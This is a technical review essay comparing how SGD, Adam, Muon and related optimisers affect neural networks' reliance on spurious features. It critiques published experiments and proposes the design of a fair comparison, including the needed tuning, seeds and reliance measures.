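Vasudeva and colleagues argue for Adam in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their theory uses points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

They analyse a two-layer network with fixed output weights, unlimited data and a loss equal to minus the margin. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the horizontal coordinate, so the boundary is a straight line. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradients, so some units end up responding to a diagonal direction and the boundary bends. The bent boundary has a lower test error under some conditions on the clusters. In experiments with log-loss, finite data and Adam in place of sign descent, the gain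 in accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

Both coordinates keep their relation to the label at test time, so neither is spurious. The theory shows that sign descent learns a second useful feature that gradient descent does not. It doesn't cover a dominant feature whose relation to the label changes at test time, so the case for Adam's robustness depends on experiments.

The simplest experiment used MNIST digits with a 2 × 2 coloured patch in one corner. One class consisted of zeros with a red patch and the other of ones and twos with a green patch, so either the digit or the patch was enough to determine the label. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network until its log-loss reached 0.005, then swapped the patch colours. Accuracy was then 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD, while a network that followed only the patch would have scored 0%. The SGD network also gave the same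 answer as a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

In a harder test, MNIST-CIFAR, the top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% or 99% of training images. Vasudeva and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, as well as the accuracy after refitting only the network's last layer on data with equal-sized groups. The refitted accuracy measures what the network has learned about the vehicles, whether or not it originally used that information.

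| Network, correlation | SGD, as trained | Adam, as trained | SGD, refitted | Adam, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

Before refitting, all of these networks relied heavily on the digit. Even Adam's 14.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Adam's advantage is mainly in the refitted columns, which matter only if balanced data is available for refitting. The experiment may also have put SGD at a disadvantage, because it started from a step size of 0.001 in every run. Barsbey and colleagues later found that larger steps consistently reduced reliance on spurious features.

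Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the step sizes for their Boolean task, which they took from Qiu and colleagues. The stable feature is a staircase function of eight inputs, and the spurious feature is a single input that agrees with it 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. They then refitted the last layer to predict each feature separately. With Adam, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the stable feature and 0.36 with the spurious one, compared with 0.51 and 0.78 with SGD. The network learned the spurious feature early with both optimisers, but soon discarded it with Adam and kept it with SGD.

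Those headline figures come from the initialisation with the largest gap. With the other three initialisations, Adam led by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Its lead grew to 10.7 points (94.2% against 83.5%) when a ninth input made the stable feature harder. Adam's advantage on this task is therefore consistent, but its size depends heavily on the set-up.

The last comparison used pretrained networks fine-tuned on four benchmarks, with four runs for each optimiser. One benchmark, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they often accompany contradiction.

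| Dataset | Average, SGD | Average, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. SGD was run with a single setting copied from earlier work, while Adam's result is the best of four settings. Idrissi and colleagues used SGD with a wider search over settings and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, so the image benchmarks provide no real evidence for Adam.

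The gaps on the text datasets are much larger. On CivilComments, though, SGD was also nearly 11 points behind in average accuracy, so it may have failed to learn the task. The MultiNLI result is more convincing, because average accuracy differs by less than 2 points and worst-group accuracy by almost 13. But Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one step size for SGD on the text datasets, so the gap still needs to be confirmed with a proper search over step sizes.

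### Muon on imbalanced data

In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and a ResNet-50 on CelebA. They tried many settings for every optimiser and, for each length of training, chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Average accuracy was similar for all optimisers, but Muon had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on both datasets. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI and about as well on CelebA in longer runs.

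Muon's advantage was clearest in a version of Coloured MNIST with a red or green background that matched the label 99% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the whole training set at every step for 500 epochs, using Muon, Signum or normalised gradient descent with momentum. With all three, the network quickly became almost perfect on the shortcut group, but with Muon it improved on the leftover group much sooner. Normalised gradient descent with momentum also keeps its steps from shrinking, so this difference must come from the direction of Muon's steps.

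To check which feature was stronger without using a trained network, they also split the training images into principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The strongest components encoded colour, while weaker ones encoded the digit's shape. An optimiser that gives more weight to weak components should therefore learn shape earlier here, as Muon did.

Muon may have balanced the update's components less than usual in these experiments, because Vasudeva and colleagues report using one round of its polynomial per step instead of the default five. With the default coefficients, one round reduces a 100-to-1 ratio between components to about 20 to 1, while five rounds make them nearly equal.

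For a linear model with squared error, they prove that spectral descent's lead over gradient descent on the rarest class grows at least in proportion to time, until spectral descent has fully learned that class. Every component in this model is useful for recognising some class, so learning them all quickly must help. The theorem doesn't cover spurious features, which add a component that the model would be better off not learning.

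On MNIST-CIFAR, Muon beat SGD throughout training. It also led Adam at first, but the two ended up about equal. On the coloured digits, Shampoo, another optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, had no discernible advantage over Adam. Since Adam doesn't balance matrix components directly, balancing them can't be the only way to improve on SGD.

Muon learned faster on the coloured digits and also did better on the leftover group, which is evidence against a general trade-off between speed and robustness. Weighting the loss by group helped even more than switching to Muon, but it requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

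### Faint and bright pixels

Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a similar-looking task. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST image, at a position that encoded the digit, so the digit and the pixel each determined which of the ten classes was correct. They trained a small convolutional network on log-loss for 10 epochs, tuning the step size for each optimiser.

They tested the network on images without the pixel and on misaligned images, in which the pixel belonged to the preceding digit. A network can't follow both features on a misaligned image, so its answer shows which one it relies on more.

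With SGD, accuracy with and without the pixel stayed about the same until accuracy without it peaked. With Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier, so even at its best checkpoint the network relied noticeably on the pixel. By the end of training, the SGD network classified most misaligned images by the digit, while the Muon network more often classified them by the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD.

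To check whether SGD was merely slower to find the pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, and SGD's accuracy on the misaligned images levelled off. They also fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of the last hidden layer, and these identified both the digit and the pixel perfectly on misaligned images, for SGD and for Muon. Both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently. In MNIST-CIFAR, by contrast, refitting the last layer left a large gap between SGD and Adam, so the networks differed in what they had learned.

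SGD had higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but fell behind as the pixel became brighter. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the optimisers learn the features. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel. Muon learns the two more evenly. The researchers conclude that no optimiser is best for spurious features in general.

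This is the best evidence that feature strength matters, because the experiment changed only the strength of one feature. But its accuracies come from the checkpoint that was most accurate on images without the pixel, and an engineer who didn't know about the pixel couldn't pick that checkpoint.

The training data also give no reason to prefer the digit to the pixel, since both predict the label perfectly. If the pixel were the intended signal and the handwriting an accident of data collection, the same networks would count as a success for Muon. Preferring the dominant feature helps only to the extent that dominant features are also stable.

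Dragutinović and colleagues therefore also trained on sets in which only 95% or 90% of images had the pixel. All three optimisers then reached nearly perfect peak accuracy on the digit alone, so the comparison had to use misaligned images. SGD was again best with a faint pixel, and Muon and Adam were better with a bright one.

Unlike Waterbirds, these runs had no training images in which the spurious feature contradicted the label. The other 5% or 10% of images had no pixel, which forced the network to learn the digit. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label throughout the leftover group, and those images push a network away from the background. The pixel experiment would be easy to repeat with a few wrongly placed pixels, and the crossover might move or disappear.

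### Tasks with shared structure

Dragutinović and colleagues give two further examples in which SGD's simplicity bias helps, though neither has a spurious feature. The first is a routing task for a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs. The network must map four symbols to the same four vectors for every source-output pair. Training covers 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD learned one shared mapping that also worked for the other 35. Spectral descent fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the others, apparently because it memorised each pair separately.

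In the second experiment, a small transformer continued sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of a fixed size. It was trained on jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on a jump of −2. With SGD, the transformer handled the new jump almost as well as the jump of 2, but it did badly with Muon and also failed with Adam.

SGD's advantage on this task depended heavily on the setup. The main experiment used squared error and a transformer made only of attention layers. With cross-entropy, neither optimiser seemed to learn the shared structure, and SGD's loss eventually exploded. SGD also lost its advantage with layer normalisation, with the usual fully connected layers between attention layers, or with smaller attention heads. Ordinary transformers use cross-entropy, normalisation and fully connected layers, so the result is weak evidence about them.

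Both tasks test the model on new combinations of familiar parts. To do well, the model has to learn one rule that covers several training cases, whereas a spurious-feature test requires it to ignore an input that was useful in training. A bias towards simple solutions could easily help on these two tasks and hurt on a spurious-feature test.

### Robustness to corrupted inputs

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a third kind of shift, damaged inputs, in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog. They also trained two GPT-2-type language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, and tested them on text with added typing errors. They tuned each optimiser separately and used three random seeds.

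Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly ahead on two kinds of damage, blur and digital artefacts, with the ResNet. Muon's networks also adapted better to new tasks. When Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained only a new final layer, Muon matched or beat the other optimisers on all four new datasets.

One reason may be that Muon spreads information over more directions. In the vision transformer, the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden layers use, averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. If noise destroys one useful feature, a network that has learned several others can still recognise the object.

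A spurious shift is different because the feature stays clear but its relation to the label changes. Using many features may then make a network no safer, since the spurious one may be among them. In the pixel task, Muon performed worse because it led the network to learn more features at once.

Ruan and colleagues also found that Muon produced larger margins in most layers, and proved a similar result for a one-layer model in which every feature is useful. However, large average margins are a poor sign of robustness to spurious features. If 95% of examples are in the shortcut group, and the classifier has weights of 2 on the stable feature and 0 on the spurious one, raising the spurious weight to 1 increases the average margin from 2 to 2.9.

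### A strong spurious feature against scattered evidence

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum on artificial rules. Most of their experiments don't test a spurious correlation. One uses a rule with thousands of irrelevant inputs and draws its test data from the training distribution. Another tests parity, the product of several signs, with no spurious feature. SGD did best on parity with ten signs, at 84.8% against 78.1% for Adam and 75.0% for Muon. But Muon's best step size was the smallest they tried, so Muon might have done better with a smaller one.

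The experiment with irrelevant inputs still provides evidence about the role of memorisation. Only 80 of the 3,124 inputs carried information about the label. On the hardest half of the examples, all three optimisers scored about 50%, which is chance. Zhang and Liu then fixed the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random initial values. Accuracy rose to 70.6% for SGD, 68.5% for Adam and 69.0% for Muon, although the network still received the same inputs. Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero only at test time didn't help. The networks had apparently fitted noise instead of learning the rule. However, fixing those weights also reduced the number of trainable weights by 97%, which could have helped in other ways.

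They also break down the effects of a spurious feature in two other tasks. In the vote task, the label is the majority of 17 signs, each hidden in its own small block of noisy inputs. A stronger spurious sign matches the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in the test. In the mode task, the label is the product of two signs. Each example uses one of three possible pairs, which occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The spurious sign in this task matches the label about 65% of the time in training. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

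| Optimiser | Vote, shortcut group | Vote, leftover group | Mode, shortcut group | Mode, leftover group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 98.2% | 35.7% | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 96.2% | 38.3% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 99.0% | 24.7% | 90.2% | 83.4% |

Of the three optimizers, Muon relied most on the spurious sign in the vote task and least in the mode task. Reversing the sign changed 74% of Muon's predictions on the vote task, compared with 58% of Adam's, but 7% on the mode task. The differences between Muon and SGD on the mode task are about as large as the variation between seeds, while Muon's deficit on the vote task is much larger.

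Zhang and Liu chose step sizes and checkpoints by accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data. Based on the group accuracies above, the three vote models would score 91.9%, 90.4% and 91.6% on such data, so Muon's heavy reliance on the spurious feature would hardly have shown up there.

In the vote task, the spurious sign adds information because the network sees the 17 true signs only through noise. When Zhang and Liu removed the spurious sign from training, all three optimisers reached about 80% accuracy, less than the 90% available from that sign alone. The best predictor for the training distribution would therefore use the spurious sign, as in the original Coloured MNIST, so some of the reliance on it comes from the data.

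The mode task also tests Muon's reputation for learning rare patterns. On the rarest pair, Muon scored 67.6%, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam. After Zhang and Liu fixed the weights on background noise, Muon scored 84.4%, SGD 84.9% and Adam 88.6%. The pair was still just as rare, so rarity alone can't explain Muon's earlier lead. Fitting the noise may have lowered Muon's score less than the others'.

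### Does relative feature strength explain the results?

The explanation Dragutinović and colleagues propose is easy to check in a linear model. Suppose the stable feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size $r$, and both always match the label. Every example then pushes the weights in the same direction. Gradient descent keeps the spurious feature's weight $r$ times the stable feature's, so the spurious feature contributes $r^2$ times as much to the output. Sign descent keeps the weights equal, so the spurious feature contributes only $r$ times as much. Spectral descent would also keep them equal if the two features belonged to separate components.

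| Size of the spurious feature, $r$ | Spurious share of the output, gradient descent | Spurious share of the output, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The ranking reverses at $r = 1$, as it did when the pixel became bright enough. The difference is permanent because no example contradicts the spurious feature. The results with coloured backgrounds fit the same pattern, since colour was the stronger feature and Muon did better than normalised momentum descent.

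It is harder to explain why the final Muon network in the pixel task followed the pixel more often than the digit. SGD favored the digit, which suggests that the digit was the stronger feature. Learning both features evenly would then reduce the digit's lead, but in the table it never puts the weaker feature ahead.

The formula that Dragutinović and colleagues use for their comparison has the same difficulty. They give each feature a strength $s_i(t)$ that grows as in the linear theory, up to a maximum of $S_i$. The feature's presence in the network's predictions is then

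$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\max\{S_i,\; s_1 + s_2\}}$$

Final strengths of 4 and 1 give final presences of 0.8 and 0.2 for both SGD and Muon, because in the linear theory both optimisers eventually learn the same components. Matching the experiment requires different final strengths for the two optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues accept this and conclude that relative strength depends on the optimiser, but the theory of learning order doesn't explain why it would.

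The coloured patch raises a similar problem. With the colours swapped, the SGD network still gave the answer implied by the digit on two-thirds of the images, so by that measure the digit was usually the stronger feature. Learning the features more evenly should then have made Adam do worse than SGD, but Adam did almost 20 points better. The size of the spurious feature doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments either, because both the patch (4 of an image's 784 pixels) and the single label-coded pixel are tiny compared with the digit. The experiments also differ in the number of classes and the type of network, and either could affect which feature dominates.

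The vote task conflicts with the account more directly, since the spurious sign is stronger than any of the 17 true ones and Muon should have had an advantage. Even combined, the true signs have less effect on the first step of gradient descent than the spurious one, because Zhang and Liu made the spurious sign larger. Each true sign has a correlation of about 0.196 with the majority, and the spurious sign has one of 0.8. If all the signs had the same size, the first step would raise the average margin in proportion to $17 \times 0.196^2 \approx 0.66$ through the true signs and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ through the spurious one. Muon may also have been unable to separate the signs, which would explain why it had no advantage, since features that predict the same label can fall into one component of the gradient.

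On Waterbirds, networks learn the background before the bird, so by this account Adam should have a clear advantage. Vasudeva and colleagues measured an advantage of 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Pretraining may help explain the small difference, because a network pretrained on ImageNet starts with good features for both birds and scenery, so the order in which it learns the rest matters less.

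The linear model also leaves out examples that contradict the spurious feature. In the Boolean task, Adam learned the spurious feature early and then dropped it, which is inconsistent with learning both features evenly. When the training data include contradicting examples, the outcome also depends on how soon the network memorises them, which none of these comparisons measured.

Both sides accept that simplicity bias can help or hurt. Vasudeva and colleagues say that it can improve accuracy on data like the training set, and Dragutinović and colleagues show it failing when the pixel is bright. They disagree about what to expect from a typical spurious feature. Vasudeva and colleagues assume that it is simpler than the stable one, which is plausible for a coloured background but may not hold for a faint mark left by a medical scanner. In most of these experiments, we can tell which feature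 was stronger only from what the trained networks did, so relative strength can only explain the results after the fact.

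## What a fair test of a new optimiser needs

A better experiment would set the strength of both features before training, so that their relative strength could predict how the optimisers rank. It would also have to separate an optimiser's speed from its effect on the solution, and both from the effects of tuning.

### What log-loss can tell us about optimisers

Puli and colleagues show that changing the loss can change which feature a model relies on, even if the data stay the same. The optimiser is also part of training, so changing it could plausibly do the same.

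The log-loss result can't predict whether a new optimiser will do better or worse. Margin control changes which classifiers have a low loss, whereas a new optimiser changes only the path that training takes and, in very long runs, the norm that defines the limit. These changes can favour either feature, depending on the data. Normalised gradient descent shows that a faster optimiser can approach the same solution as a slower one. Dragutinović and colleagues call the log-loss result "orthogonal" and use it only to motivate their experiments.

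### Judging optimisers by their solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, make the general case for such tests. They argue that researchers have judged optimisers mainly by speed because they think of training as a convex problem, where every good method reaches the same minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones. The paper slightly overstates the contrast with convex problems. Log-loss is convex for a linear model, yet gradient descent and Adam approach different classifiers on separable data, which strengthens the argument.

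Their main experiment tested forgetting. They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. They tuned each optimiser separately and gave all three the same initial weights in each of ten trials. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks best, and their hidden layers used fewer directions. But Ruan and colleagues found that Muon, which also works on whole weight matrices, made hidden layers use more directions than SGD or Adam did. So it's risky to infer an optimiser's bias from its similarity to another.

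Pascanu and colleagues' other example is a deliberately slow optimiser. It multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, so small weights hardly move and engineers can delete many of them after training. They accept that changing the model could often have the same effect, but argue that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change only the optimiser.

Neither example involves a spurious feature, but the argument applies to any property of the solution that training loss doesn't measure. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* includes the question of which optimisers and architectures most favour helpful or deceptive behaviour.

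### Choosing the data

The stable feature has to be enough to determine the label, so that any reliance on the spurious one comes from the training procedure. Computing the labels from the stable feature doesn't guarantee this, because the network's input may contain only a noisy version of that feature, as in Zhang and Liu's vote task.

A simple check is to train the same network on data in which the spurious feature is random. If its accuracy isn't close to 100%, the task is unsuitable. The check should include every optimiser, since an optimiser that learns the stable feature poorly even on this data will seem to favour the spurious one.

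Experimenters can use similar runs to measure the strength of each feature in advance. They train one model on data in which only the stable feature predicts the label and another on data in which only the spurious feature does, then count the steps each model needs to reach, say, 95% accuracy. The feature that takes fewer steps to learn is the stronger one for that optimiser.

The experiment should vary the size of the spurious feature separately from its correlation with the label, because optimisers respond to them differently. In the linear data of Puli and colleagues, let $B$ be the size of the spurious feature and $\alpha$ the share of examples in which it matches the label. After one step, the spurious feature's contribution to the output, relative to the stable feature's, is

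$$(2\alpha - 1)B^2 \ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad B \ \text{ for sign descent.}$$

Sign descent ignores the strength of the correlation because it uses only the gradient's sign.

| Size $B$ | Match with the label | Head start, gradient descent | Head start, sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 80 | 10 |

With $B = 3$, changing only the correlation reverses which method favours the spurious feature more. An experiment with one size and one correlation could therefore make either optimiser look less reliant on that feature. These figures cover only the first step and ignore noise, but the optimisers may also differ later in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a stronger spurious feature holds back the stable one under SGD, and Adam and Muon may not respond in the same way.

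The training set also needs some examples in which the spurious feature contradicts the label, because real datasets usually have them. The network needs hidden layers, because what is special about Muon doesn't appear in a linear model with one output.

### Tuning each optimiser separately

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows how much a shared setting can distort a comparison. Xin compared ordinary weight decay in Muon with a variant that weakens the decay as the step size shrinks. With the same settings, the variant had an advantage of 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Ordinary decay would have needed about 1.5 times as much computation to catch up. After Xin tuned each method, the advantage fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, equivalent to 3% of the computation. The shared setting had been too strong for both methods, but it hurt ordinary decay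 more.

A fair test needs to search over step size and weight decay together, because each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to their product. The best value of one therefore depends on the other, and a search that varies only one can miss the narrow range of combinations that work well. In the pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues searched over step sizes for all three optimisers but fixed Muon's weight decay at 0.1. A wider search could change their result, since default ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA depended heavily on these two settings.

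An approach that takes less compute is to rescale Muon's updates and reuse the settings found for AdamW, as in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026). If all the singular values of an $A \times B$ update are 1, its entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$. Multiplying the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ makes that size 0.2, which is about the size of AdamW's updates. This is a sensible starting point for a search, but it only matches the size of the updates. There is no reason to expect the same setting to minimise spurious reliance for both optimisers.

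A fair test should also try enough configurations of each optimiser, and the same number for each. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on four tasks, then calculated the expected result of trying only a few of them at random. With one attempt, AdamW's validation loss averaged over training was 7.5% worse than the best available, and Muon's was 13.7% worse. With ten attempts, the figures were 0.1% and 0.7%. A small search would therefore have made Muon look worse than it is. For spurious reliance, publishing the results of every configuration would help, because an optimiser that works well with most settings is more useful than one that needs a lucky choice.

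Settings found on a small model may not suit a larger one. When Xin extrapolated from the two smallest models to the third, the predicted product of step size and weight decay was too large by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This error raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, while the tuned methods differed by only 0.005 at that size.

A comparison of optimisers should also state which layers each one trains. Standard Muon leaves the output layer and several other parts of the network to AdamW. In the language models of Akhtar and colleagues, Muon updated only 27% and 42% of the weights. The output layer's optimiser matters for spurious features because that layer sets how much each learned feature counts. Repeating the comparison with the same optimiser for the output layer in every run would show whether that layer is responsible for the difference.

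### When to compare

A claim that faster learning has a drawback first needs evidence that one optimiser learned faster on the task. Muon's lead over AdamW varies a lot. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that Muon needed only about 10% less training text than AdamW for a language model with 1.2 billion weights. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon was ahead on all four tasks after the same amount of data. But its optimiser steps took up 56–70% of the training time, against 6–9% for AdamW, and AdamW was ahead on both language tasks after the same amount of time. Their models were small and their implementation of Muon was basic, so the ranking may differ on larger systems.

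To separate speed from the choice of solution, researchers should compare optimisers at three points:

- **At equal training loss.** If two networks rely equally on the spurious feature whenever their losses match, the faster optimiser has only reached the same stage sooner.
- **At peak accuracy on data without the spurious correlation.** This is the best result that ideal early stopping could give, though an engineer who doesn't know about the feature can't find this point.
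- **At the end of a long run.** This shows whether a difference lasts.

The size of the difference between optimisers depends on when they are compared. In the Boolean task of Vasudeva and colleagues, the refitted SGD network predicted the spurious feature better than the refitted Adam network did. The gap between their correlations with that feature was 0.42 at the lowest training loss both optimisers reached, and 0.61 by the end of training.

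### Choosing the run and the number of seeds

Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints twice, first by worst-group accuracy on validation data and then without group labels. The first choice shows what an optimiser can achieve, and the second shows what an engineer is likely to get. The gap between the two results can be large, as it was for default ERM on CelebA.

Group labels help only if the validation set has enough leftover examples. Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their small validation sets because engineers in fields such as medicine often have nothing better. If a validation set has 50 leftover images and the true accuracy on them is 70%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Among 24 equally good configurations, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 13 points above average. With 500 leftover images,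 it would score about 4 points above average.

The final measurements therefore need a large, separate test set. Akhtar and colleagues fixed every setting, checkpoint and analysis rule before they looked at their test set. They also retrained the chosen configurations with five new seeds, using the same seeds for both optimisers. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

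The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how much the results vary between runs. If worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, about seven seeds per optimiser give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Puli and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9.4 points for default ERM on CelebA, though from only two seeds. With that much variation, the experiment would need more than 50 seeds per optimiser.

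### Measures of reliance

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on a spurious feature, because the test data usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. In the Boolean task, the SGD network's test accuracy was almost 90%, but after refitting it could predict the stable feature only about 75% of the time, so the spurious feature probably raised its test accuracy.

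Worst-group accuracy is better and works on real datasets, but a group can also score badly because its examples are difficult. To avoid this problem, researchers can change only the spurious feature, for example by pasting the same bird onto the other background, and count how many predictions change. A changed prediction is direct evidence of reliance on that feature. This test is easy to run on artificial data but hard on CelebA, where nobody can change a person's gender without altering the rest of the photograph.

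Removing the feature tests how well the network does without it, but may produce images unlike any in training. In MNIST-CIFAR, Vasudeva and colleagues replaced the digit with a black rectangle. With a ResNet-18 and a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was then 1.7% for SGD and 20.6% for Adam. A network that answered "truck" for every such image would score 0% on its worst group and 50% on average. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the network defaulting to one answer when the digit is missing. Replacing the digit with a random one would be a fairer test.

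Refitting the last layer on balanced data, by contrast, measures what the hidden layers have learned and not what the original network used.

These measures can disagree about which optimiser is better. Suppose the hidden layers pass two signals to the last layer. The bird signal equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus normally distributed noise, and the background signal is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Optimiser A learns a bird signal with a noise level of 0.5 and gives the background 0.9 times as much weight as the bird. Optimiser B learns a noisier bird signal, with a noise level of 1, but gives the background only 0.2 times as much weight.

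| Measure | Optimiser A | Optimiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 95% of examples in the shortcut group | 97.9% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Predictions that change when the background is flipped | 42% | 10% |
| Accuracy with the background signal set to zero | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy after refitting | 97.7% | 84.1% |

B is better if engineers use the network as trained, and A is better if they can refit it on balanced data. Someone without group labels would choose A for its higher average accuracy and so get the network that relies more on the background.

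A test should report at least one measure of what the network uses and one of what it has learned, because the two can rank optimisers differently. Vasudeva and colleagues' results for a ResNet-34 with a 99% correlation are a weak example from a real experiment. SGD was ahead by 0.08 points in worst-group accuracy, which is within the noise, while Adam was ahead by 21.5 points after refitting.

### Crossing two losses with three optimisers

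Varying both the loss and the optimiser in one experiment would help to identify the mechanism. No published study appears to have tested log-loss and margin control with each of SGD, Adam and Muon on a spurious feature. Puli and colleagues compared losses on benchmarks using only Adam and AdamW, and Vasudeva and colleagues ran SGD and Adam with only log-loss. Dragutinović and colleagues came closest with their number-cycle task, but it has no spurious feature. SGD's advantage on that task disappeared with cross-entropy, so an optimiser's effect can depend on the loss.

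A suitable task would be to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using a small convolutional network, with a coloured patch as the spurious feature. The two classes are about equally common, so margin control can use one target for both. The experiment could use four levels of patch brightness and correlations of 75%, 90% and 99%. Each combination of loss and optimiser would get 24 configurations, which would cover step size and weight decay and, with margin control, would also have to cover penalty strength.

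The two losses have different scales, so comparing networks at equal training loss means little. One could instead compare them when they correctly classify the same share of the leftover training examples.

The next table uses invented accuracies to illustrate the pattern that each mechanism would produce on images with a faint patch whose colour has been flipped.

| Mechanism | Log-loss: SGD, Adam, Muon | Margin control: SGD, Adam, Muon | Further evidence |
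|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | 80, 65, 60 | 85, 70, 65 | Ranking reverses with a bright patch |
| Max-margin preference | 70, 40, 60 | 95, 95, 95 | Longer training with log-loss doesn't help |
| Memorisation before the stable feature is learned | 70, 40, 60 | 95, 95, 95 | Fresh examples remove the differences |
| Statistical skew | 98, 98, 98 | 98, 98, 98 | Brightening the patch at test time causes errors only with log-loss |

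If the order of learning causes the gaps between optimisers, the gaps should remain when the loss changes, since both losses give the spurious feature the same initial advantage. If the gaps arise because log-loss keeps rewarding larger margins, margin control should remove most of them.

The two middle rows have the same accuracies because the crossing alone can't separate these mechanisms. Margin control removes the preference for the max-margin solution, and it also keeps the gradients from vanishing once the network has memorised the leftover group. The test therefore also needs longer runs and runs with fresh examples. Margin control might also fail if the network can equalise the margins by memorising, so a small effect would not rule out either mechanism.

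A general trade-off between speed and robustness would imply the stronger claim that the faster optimiser relies more on the patch at every brightness and correlation, and that the same optimiser also relies more on it when a larger step size speeds up training. Barsbey and colleagues' results with large steps are already evidence against this. Adding normalised gradient descent to the comparison would test it further, because that method speeds up training but, unlike Muon, does not balance the components of each update.

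The experiment is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Two losses, three optimisers, four levels of brightness and three correlations make 72 conditions. Each needs 24 tuning runs and seven final runs, for a total of 2,232 runs. Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments each took minutes on one graphics processor. At five minutes per run, all the runs would take about eight days, and repeating them with fresh examples would roughly double that.
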